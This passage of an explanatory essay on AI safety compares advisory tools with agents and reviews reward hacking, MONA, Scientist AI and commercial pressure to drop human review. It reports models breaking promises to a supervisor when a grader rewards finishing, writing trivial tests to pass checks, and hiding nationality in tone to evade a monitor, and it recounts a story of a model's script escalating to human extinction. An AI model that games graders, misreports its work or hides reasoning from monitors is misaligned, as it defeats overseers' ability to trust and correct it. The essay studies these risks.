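The team applied this to four stages of an o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models weren't simply more responsive to everything in the documents.

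The result was more worrying in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. This time, of the grader and OpenAI's leadership, the documents described one as valuing honesty and the other as valuing finished tasks.

| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
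|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late model broke promises about as often before reading the documents as after, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. Its honesty therefore seems to depend largely on what it predicts the grader will reward. A second test, about falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

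The method also identified Redwood's two models. On short Python tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents described coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so training against an exploitable scorer had apparently taught these models something broader than how to edit tests.

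The evidence about o3 comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed. The team checked several other explanations for the rise and found none that fit, but training on invented documents could also have side effects that the team didn't measure. The results make it likely that outcome training can increase reward-seeking, but they don't show how much remains in released models after safety training.

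### How much wrappers still add

Wrappers made a large difference to older models. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50% without changing the model's weights. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, o3-mini's rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores come from the best of many agents, so luck probably inflated them somewhat. But the improvements also carried over to other models and tasks, which wouldn't happen if they were only luck.

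Newer models seem to need less guidance on how to work. Zhang and colleagues observe that better models have allowed simpler wrappers on coding benchmarks. Wen and colleagues found that prescribing a workflow often made their agents worse. Assigning each agent a different research direction did help, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on the same few ideas. In *SpecBench*, nearly all combinations of agent and search strategy scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so a better search could improve those scores little. Scores on the hidden tests still differed greatly between strategies.

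Zhang and colleagues expect tools, external memory and parallel work to remain useful, since a model can't contain them in its weights. A wrapper still controls what an agent can see and how many times it can submit. But current agents run tests, compare versions and choose seeds on their own, so some search remains even when the outer search is removed.

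## Is a system that only proposes plans safer than one that carries them out?

Capable models now run searches on their own, so it may be easier to take away their power to act than to stop them from searching. A system without that power would look for a good plan and show it to a person, who decides what to do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for such systems in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI).

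### Karnofsky's tools and agents

Karnofsky's main example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It scores many possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but its search doesn't favor routes that would trick him, because it doesn't select routes for their effect on what he believes.

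He describes two kinds of program that both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and other high-scoring actions. The kettle seller's program is an agent if it sends the email with the highest sales forecast, and a tool if it lists the best emails with their forecasts.

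Karnofsky thought advanced AI would probably work as a tool by default, since nearly all existing software can work that way. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to its users. He accepted that people might still build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but thought the solution was to stop those people with security measures.

Both kinds of program run the same search, so the extra protection comes from the person's check, which can greatly reduce the risk. The program that picks the best of 1,000 kettle emails sends a false guarantee 63% of the time. If the seller instead reads down the ranking, catches each false guarantee with 90% probability, and sends the first email that seems acceptable, that chance drops to about 10%. But this check works only because the seller knows what guarantees the shop offers.

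### Plans that people can't check

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* accepts that a planning system of this kind might be the best design, but denies that it would avoid the hard safety problems. A route planner can't examine every route, so it takes shortcuts, and its suggestion depends partly on them. A planner that could handle any problem would rely on shortcuts far more. Its plans would then depend only partly on the user's goal, and partly on which plans the program finds easily.

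People may also be unable to understand or check the reasons for a plan. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended pawn move is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as claimed. After a dozen such answers, users might require plans to be understandable, and the program would then have to choose its words by their effect on the reader.

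Yudkowsky borrows an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

That program ranks possible reports by what the reader will do. Karnofsky's tool ranks actions and then displays the result in a fixed format, so the example doesn't apply to the tool as he described it. The example does apply once someone also optimizes the report, and this is tempting because nobody can read billions of move sequences.

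A person's approval protects well against bad plans when plans are hard to find but easy to check. Yudkowsky notes that computer scientists needed 30 years to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. Yet anyone can check one of those solutions by turning the cube, just as Lean can check a proof that no person could have found. Approval protects much less when the plan is a DNA sequence or a long business strategy, whose flaws may appear only after someone has carried it out. Yudkowsky wrote that he had made little progress on stating precisely what human approval adds.

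### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's best plan will often be to turn the tool into an agent. The user wants a plan that makes the best use of the available resources, including the AI itself, which may be better at the job than any employee. Making the AI an agent with the user's goal is therefore a strong plan for almost any goal, and it becomes stronger as the AI becomes more capable. The plan need not openly propose this. It could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

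A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create agents, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. He was confident of the effect only in a toy example, and said that finding out how far it generalizes would be a much longer project. Another comment in the thread was that Google Maps doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge Wells.

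Google Maps avoids the problem because it searches only over roads. Armstrong's argument applies only to planners whose options include changes to the planner itself. General language models meet this condition. If a kettle seller asks one for a growth plan, it may well recommend letting an AI agent run the email campaign, since human consultants recommend that too. Producing this advice takes no superhuman search, but the seller can recognize it and refuse. Finding a plan that hides the same result from a careful reader would take a much stronger search.

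### A harmless model that writes the loop

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by Veedrac, is a story about a language model with no goals and no memory between runs. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

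The user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the user had run it. In this scenario, some copies of the model notice that their efforts are poorly coordinated. They write code to track the remaining time, recover from errors and store results, and the best-organized branch shuts down the others. The system keeps improving itself and eventually kills everyone.

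Veedrac argues that the agent in the story arose because it was an effective answer to an open-ended request for results. Nobody had set out to build an agent, and the model had no goal of becoming one. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could suggest calling a different model. Veedrac grants that a model without goals is safer in one respect, because it isn't trying to get the user to run the script.

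A critic commenting on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* argued that agency and optimization power are not independent under any reasonable definition of the two. The story partly supports the critic, because the script becomes powerful only after it starts running, testing and selecting.

Writing the script requires little more than knowing what a programmer might try. About a year later, AutoGPT was running a similar loop. But agents of that generation failed at most tasks. The catastrophe in the story requires models that can repair and reorganize a large system without help, and a user who runs unknown code with internet access. The agents of 2026 have much more of the necessary skill, and many users give them internet access.

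### What a predictor does when asked for a plan

Veedrac's model is not strictly a predictor, because its developers also tuned it to give helpful answers. Suppose a kettle seller instead asks a pure predictor what a competent marketer would propose. As with a single sampled email, the predictor draws one plan without comparing results. The marketers it imitates did all the searching for what works, so the seller can check the plan about as well as one from a human marketer.

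The prompt can change this. If the seller asks for the plan that a perfect planner would find, the most accurate prediction is the output of a very strong search. A weak model would write what people imagine a perfect planner might say, but a capable enough model might have to do some of the search internally to predict its result. It could then produce plans that people can't check, even without a wrapper.

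A wrapper that ranks many plans by forecast profit adds such a search more directly, even if it only displays the winner.

### When approval is the score

A person who chooses among proposed plans is also scoring them, based on how good they look. If two plans are identical except that one understates its risks, people will tend to choose that one, even if no one meant to mislead them.

Selection has a small effect when there are few proposals. If a program draws three plans at random and a person picks one, the best-of-n limit means that no type of plan becomes more than three times as likely as in a single draw. The effect can be much larger if the program draws 1,000 plans and shows the three that people are most likely to approve. This screens out plans with flaws that people would notice, but not those with flaws they would miss.

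Training on approvals compounds the problem, just as training on attempts that pass a flawed test does. Suppose 1% of a model's plans hide a serious risk, and people approve 90% of these because they seem to offer better results, but only 30% of the plans that don't hide one. If the approval rates stay the same and the model learns to imitate the approved plans perfectly in each round of training, 71% of its plans will hide a serious risk after five rounds, even though it has never carried one out.

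### Supervising steps instead of results

One way to avoid rewarding results is process supervision, which rewards a model for each step that a judge considers sound. It requires a judge who can evaluate the steps. A less obvious weakness is that ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over a whole task, so training can favor an early step because it makes later steps score better.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a Gemini model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests.

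MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and is the researchers' solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes the reward for the current step plus the expected rewards for all later steps:

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t} r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step *t* and $a_t$ is the action. MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

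$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. Suppose a sales agent's first email spreads a rumor that kettles are about to run out, and its second email sells hundreds. Ordinary training reinforces the rumor because of the later sales. MONA reinforces the rumor only if the first email made enough sales by itself or the overseer approved of it.

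In the programming test, MONA used the same step rewards as ordinary training. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score but wrote better code. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they think the prompt affected how it learned.

In another test, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the artificial data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA,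 the model did not learn this code, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

### What MONA costs

A toy problem called Camera Dropbox shows both the promise and the drawback. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original results and adds experiments in which trained classifiers supply the approval.

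| Training | Agent cheats | Agent does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a program that already had the intended solution, which a real overseer often won't have. With learned approval, the agent usually did nothing useful, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath's best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might improve the agent or bring back the cheating.

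Approval also has to stay independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned. A more cautious overseer avoids this but will reject good plans that it doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a winning move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, and MONA would be unlikely to teach one like it.

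MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing the expected test answers directly into the code. A model can also gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The researchers therefore recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring, but thought much more capable systems might need MONA.

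### Scientist AI

LawZero's Scientist AI removes all rewards for results from the predictor's training. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to general-purpose agents. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one defender of such designs argued that the more training depends on outcomes, the more likely it is to create a dangerous agent.

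Imitating human text can also teach a model human goals, so the design relabels the text before training. An advertiser's sentence "This kettle never breaks" becomes a record that the advertiser made this claim. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true as part of explaining why the advertiser made it. When asked about the kettle, the predictor should then estimate the facts instead of imitating an advertisement.

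The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers must not reward or select a version of it based on what happened after people used its predictions. If a forecast of a kettle shortage causes a rush to buy kettles, developers can use the rush as data for a later model, but they can't count it in favor of the model that made the forecast.

A forecast of a shortage and a forecast of normal sales might each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the code around the predictor, which has to use explicit criteria that people can audit. That code therefore still makes some choices based on their consequences.

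Their main result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each group, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

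Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards such coordination. Most of the disagreement about the design's safety therefore concerns these two assumptions, which the proof doesn't establish. The bound also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

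### Search around an honest predictor

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises Armstrong's objection again, arguing that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer could include building an agent to do it. Scientist AI's defense is a guardrail that withholds an answer or blocks an action if the predictor estimates that it is too likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* adds that the surrounding code could require human approval for some actions.

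LawZero describes the design as a generator of ideas whose output a neutral estimator checks. It therefore has the usual weakness of a search with an imperfect verifier. Suppose only 1% of the generator's plans for an ambitious goal are safe, and the estimator accepts 90% of safe plans and 1% of harmful ones. A program that keeps proposing plans until the estimator accepts one will end up with a harmful plan 52% of the time. This can happen even if the estimator has no hidden goal and only makes occasional mistakes. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce the risk, but the system would then often return no plan.

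The design also excludes training on the results of the model's own actions, which is how developers have made recent agents more capable. LawZero hopes that better explanations of the data will make up for the loss, but has not yet shown that they will. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

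In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany will provide up to $300 million for the project. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

Bengio used to present Scientist AI only as an alternative to agents. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, reports that he has since extended the design and now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics worry that leading models are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

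## Do commercial incentives push advisory tools to become agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky's proposal, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicts that customers will prefer agents to advisers. If they do, building a safe adviser won't protect anyone. Gwern argues that agents save money and time because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also argues that agents become better at answering questions because they learn by choosing what to look up, compute or test.

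### People as the slow step

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

However much faster one part of a process becomes, the whole process can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the original time that part took. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, *p* is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed.

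The incentive to remove the person who checks the AI's work grows as the AI improves. Suppose the AI takes 30 minutes to prepare a marketing campaign for a kettle, and a person takes another 30 to check it.

| Speed of the AI | Total time with the check | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 1 | 2 times |
| 10 times as fast | 33 minutes | 1.8 | 11 times |
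| 100 times as fast | 30.3 minutes | 1.98 | 101 times |

The person works at the same speed throughout, but the check goes from half of the total time to nearly all of it.

This matters only where delay causes losses. A shop that sends one campaign a week loses nothing by waiting half an hour. The law also describes a single job, so a company with 100 campaigns could have 100 people check them at the same time. It would then have to worry about wages instead of delay.

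People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

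Chess has an exact measure of success, so players could see when their own choices had started to worsen their results. The kettle seller's check is different because it can catch false guarantees that increase forecast sales. Dropping the check might raise measured sales and still be bad for the shop.

### Acting as a way to learn

Suppose all customers will pay up to the same price for a kettle, somewhere between 0 and 100 dollars, and the seller wants to find that price. An agent can try 50 dollars, then 75 or 25 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow the answer to within 10 cents. An adviser that has only old records of sales attempts at random prices would need about 2,000 of them to do as well. Gwern cites the general result that a learner that chooses its own examples can sometimes reach an error of ε with on the order of log(1/ε) examples instead of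 1/ε.

He finds the same advantage inside AI systems, which do better when they can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and which examples to train on. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Agent loops benefit too. Because ReAct could look up facts, none of its failures that researchers examined involved invented facts.

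But unlike trying out prices, looking up a fact or running code in a sealed test environment doesn't affect customers. An adviser with read-only web access and a place to run code gets much of the benefit, and the seller can still decide which emails to send. Gwern's second argument is therefore a stronger case for letting tools gather information than for letting them act freely. It supports using full agents mainly when the missing information can come only from real-world experiments, as with the kettle's price.

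### The "trivial proof"

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. If *T* is the set of strategies open to the tool, *A* the set open to the agent, and *V* the value of the result, then

$$T \subseteq A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{a \in A} V(a) \ \ge\ \max_{a \in T} V(a)$$

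The proof is correct, because adding options can't make the best option worse. But it describes the best possible agent, which training may not produce. Gwern says that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and that where action does help, it has to plan far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. He also acknowledges that a reader might accept the proof and still think that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

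The first condition can easily fail. Suppose an agent tries 20 kinds of promotion, none of which affects sales, and adopts any that passes a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. It has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of adopting at least one useless promotion and wasting money that a tool unable to run promotions would not have spent.

The proof also assumes that the agent chooses by true value. Real systems choose by a proxy score, and an agent with more options has more ways to raise that score without improving the result. A program that can only write emails might offer a false guarantee. If it can also post on the shop's website, it might write fake customer reviews. The highest available score then rises while true quality falls, as can happen in best-of-n sampling with a larger *n*.

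The proof still shows that the best possible agent would perform at least as well as the best possible tool. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train. Whether customers prefer them depends on how close real agents come to the best possible performance and how serious their mistakes are.

### Are bounded services enough?

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that customers want services, such as translation, engineering design or medical research, and that many task-focused AI systems could together provide all of them, including the service of developing new services. Some of these systems could be agents with limited tasks. Drexler sees little practical demand for a single general agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

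Drexler agrees with Gwern that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defense and financial trading. He expects people to keep the strategic decisions, because these are less urgent and more is at stake. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader loses little by choosing among them. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy includes plans for immediate retaliation.

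Drexler also has an answer to Amdahl's law, at least for research on basic AI technology. He distinguishes between people participating in the work, setting its objectives, and monitoring it. Only participation puts a person inside the loop, where they can slow it down. He treats systems that act on the outside world as a separate problem, but the idea carries over to some extent. The kettle seller could set a budget and a list of permitted claims on Monday, let an agent send emails all week without approving each one, and watch the results.

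In some industries, human involvement is part of what the customer is buying. An engineer can't produce a good design without finding out what the client wants. In medical research, laws and institutional rules often require human oversight, so a company can't gain an advantage by removing it.

Drexler concedes, however, that the services he describes would make general agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build such agents unless others actively prevent it. He also sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Language models have since made the step from service to agent smaller than his picture of specialized components suggests. The same model can translate, write code and plan a campaign, so turning it into a general agent may take little more than running it in a loop and giving it some permissions.

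Competition can also make a tool worse even if it never becomes an agent. Suppose an advisory program has two plans for the kettle seller. The honest plan is worth $100 if followed, and the seller would follow it half the time. The other is worth $80, but its flattering description would persuade the seller 90% of the time. If the program ranks plans by expected value, it will recommend the flattering one, which is worth $72 on average, over the honest one, which is worth $50. Drexler proposes ranking each plan by its value assuming the client follows it, which removes the reward for persuasion. But he warns that developers who compete for users may still sell the more persuasive adviser.

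### Agents without long-term goals

Agents may not need long-term goals of their own, even if they outsell tools. The economic argument only requires the person and the AI together to pursue the person's goal. A kettle seller could choose a task every morning and have an agent plan and act until evening. This could be nearly as profitable as using an agent that plans for years, since the seller would set the long-term goals.

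This arrangement limits how far ahead the system optimizes but not how strongly, so a very capable planner could still do serious damage in a day. The seller also has to remain competent enough to choose good tasks. If the AI became much better at choosing them, the economic argument for delegation would apply to the morning decision too.

An agent could instead only imitate a good human marketer at each step, as a pure predictor would. Such an agent is unlikely to find a campaign that no marketer would think of, so companies that want better-than-human performance have a reason to add a search for campaigns that get results.

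### When a check is worth its cost

Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he thinks the pressure will remain. A simple calculation shows how strong these forces need to be. Let *e* be the chance that an action is harmful, *k* the share of harmful actions that a person would catch, *L* the company's loss from each one, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays for itself if

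$$k\,e\,L > c$$

Suppose one kettle email in 10,000 makes a costly promise, and a staff member who checks every email catches 90% of these promises, at a cost of $1 per email in staff time. If each such promise would cost the shop $50,000, checking saves an average of $4.50 per email, well above the $1 it costs. If each would cost $1,000, checking saves only 9 cents per email, and the shop has a financial reason to stop.

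*L* includes only the losses that fall on the company. If most of the harm falls on others, the company may drop a check that would be worthwhile for society. Liability law can raise *L*, and a regulator can require the check even when the company would otherwise drop it. Better AI gives the company more reason to drop the check, because it lowers *e* and makes each check less likely to find anything. A company that underestimates *e*, or fears that a rival will move first, may drop the check even when keeping it would be in its own interest.

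### From chat to unattended work

In the spring of 2023, the best-known language models were chatbots, and agents such as AutoGPT were unreliable experiments. Two years later, the largest developers were marketing agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects their announcements to support its claim that companies build agents because it makes business sense. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft's 2025 developer conference promoted an "age of AI agents". Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes 2025 as the year AI became a "proactive partner". These statements show what the companies wanted to sell, but not how much customers used agents.

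Some coding products now act with less human direction. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Osmani, lists features that let two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, pursue a stated goal, run in the background or start work on a schedule. In the most automated setup he describes, a program turns a backlog of tasks into continuous work, and people step in only when something fails.

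Usage also grew. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed data on supervision. It covers Claude Code and about a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A typical turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

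| Measure | Newer users or simpler tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |
| Actions with some human involvement, in other companies' agents | 87% | 67% |

The first row supports Gwern's forecast. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and experienced users are about twice as likely to turn this off. But the second row shows that they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The agent also provides some of the oversight, since on complex tasks it stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it.

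The last row is less reassuring because it shows that people were less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes can be harder to notice. Approving every step is also less practical when there are hundreds, so Amdahl's law matters most in these cases.

These figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the other companies' agent actions were in software engineering. A Claude model did the classifying. People who stay with Claude Code for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, in which case experience explains less of the difference than it appears to in the table.

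### What happened to the human reviewers

Software companies normally have a second programmer review each code change, so they are a good place to look for a human bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

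A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month, when it was labeling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Longer working hours explained little of the gain, and the added changes were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. This closely matches Gwern's argument. AI sped up coding, review became the slow step, and the company automated much of the review too.

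The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of later fixes both stayed flat, so the reduced human attention caused no obvious drop in quality. Those measures don't include faults that nobody had noticed yet. The company had also made pull requests its target, which gave developers a reason to produce more of them, useful or not. It was an unusually favorable case because it put no limit on spending for AI tools. He and colleagues consider the results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

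Open-source projects show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to have a formal review from a person other than the author. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes, including those without signs of AI.

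Most code reviewers who use AI stay involved in the review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft review comments with a person involved, and 13% to 23% let it comment autonomously. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests was pushing people toward AI review.

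Google has automated the writing of code faster than the decisions around it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later, and that engineers still review the AI's code. Agents and developers together finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. By Amdahl's law, the work people still did in that project can have taken at most a sixth of the original time. Keeping people involved therefore doesn't always limit the speed-up to twofold.

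In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Amdahl's law predicts this result if writing code was never the slowest part of the research. But the 88% figure can't be used directly in the formula, because it counts a change that needed one sentence of instruction the same as one that needed a day of work.

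The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a month later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

### Selling agents and keeping control

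The evidence from 2023 to 2026 supports Gwern's forecast that people would buy agents and stop checking every step. It doesn't show that competition forces people to give up control altogether. Most agents in Anthropic's data had some human involvement, and users who approved actions automatically could still interrupt the agent.

Microsoft, a large seller of agents, published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft shows that a company can promote agents while promising control,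 but not that its products will behave as promised. A model that stops when a rule blocks its task will also finish fewer tasks than a rival that works around the rule, and customers may prefer the rival.

How much time human control adds depends on which actions need approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined were irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions of six seconds each, and a person needs a minute to approve one, approving all of them would make the job eleven times as long. Approving only the eight irreversible ones would make it 8% longer, and few customers would pay much to avoid that delay.

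This works only if few actions are irreversible and the system can reliably tell which ones are. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is most of what the kettle seller's agent does. If the agent sends 1,000 emails a minute and the seller checks every ten minutes, up to 10,000 customers could receive a false guarantee before anyone stops it. The seller could limit the agent to 50 emails between checks, but then the agent would again have to wait for a person.

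## Do these findings show that wrapped predictors could be catastrophic?

The failures researchers have measured so far are mostly modest, such as summaries that people liked less, wrong answers to math problems, and programs that failed hidden tests. AI safety researchers fear disasters on the scale of a nationwide blackout or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody can safely test for those directly, so the argument that stronger search could lead from modest failures to disasters rests mostly on theory.

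An imperfect scorer isn't enough to show that a wrapped predictor could be catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the known ways proxies fail don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimization always makes things worse. A kettle seller who draws too many emails, for example, only loses some sales. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a strong enough search would also destroy things people had before the search began.

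### Two baselines for a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues make the most direct attempt to show this. Their results concern consequentialist objectives, which judge outcomes instead of actions.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The upper one, contemporary value, is the best average result of a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world about as good as it was. The lower one, primordial value, is the best average result of a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold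 between these two values.

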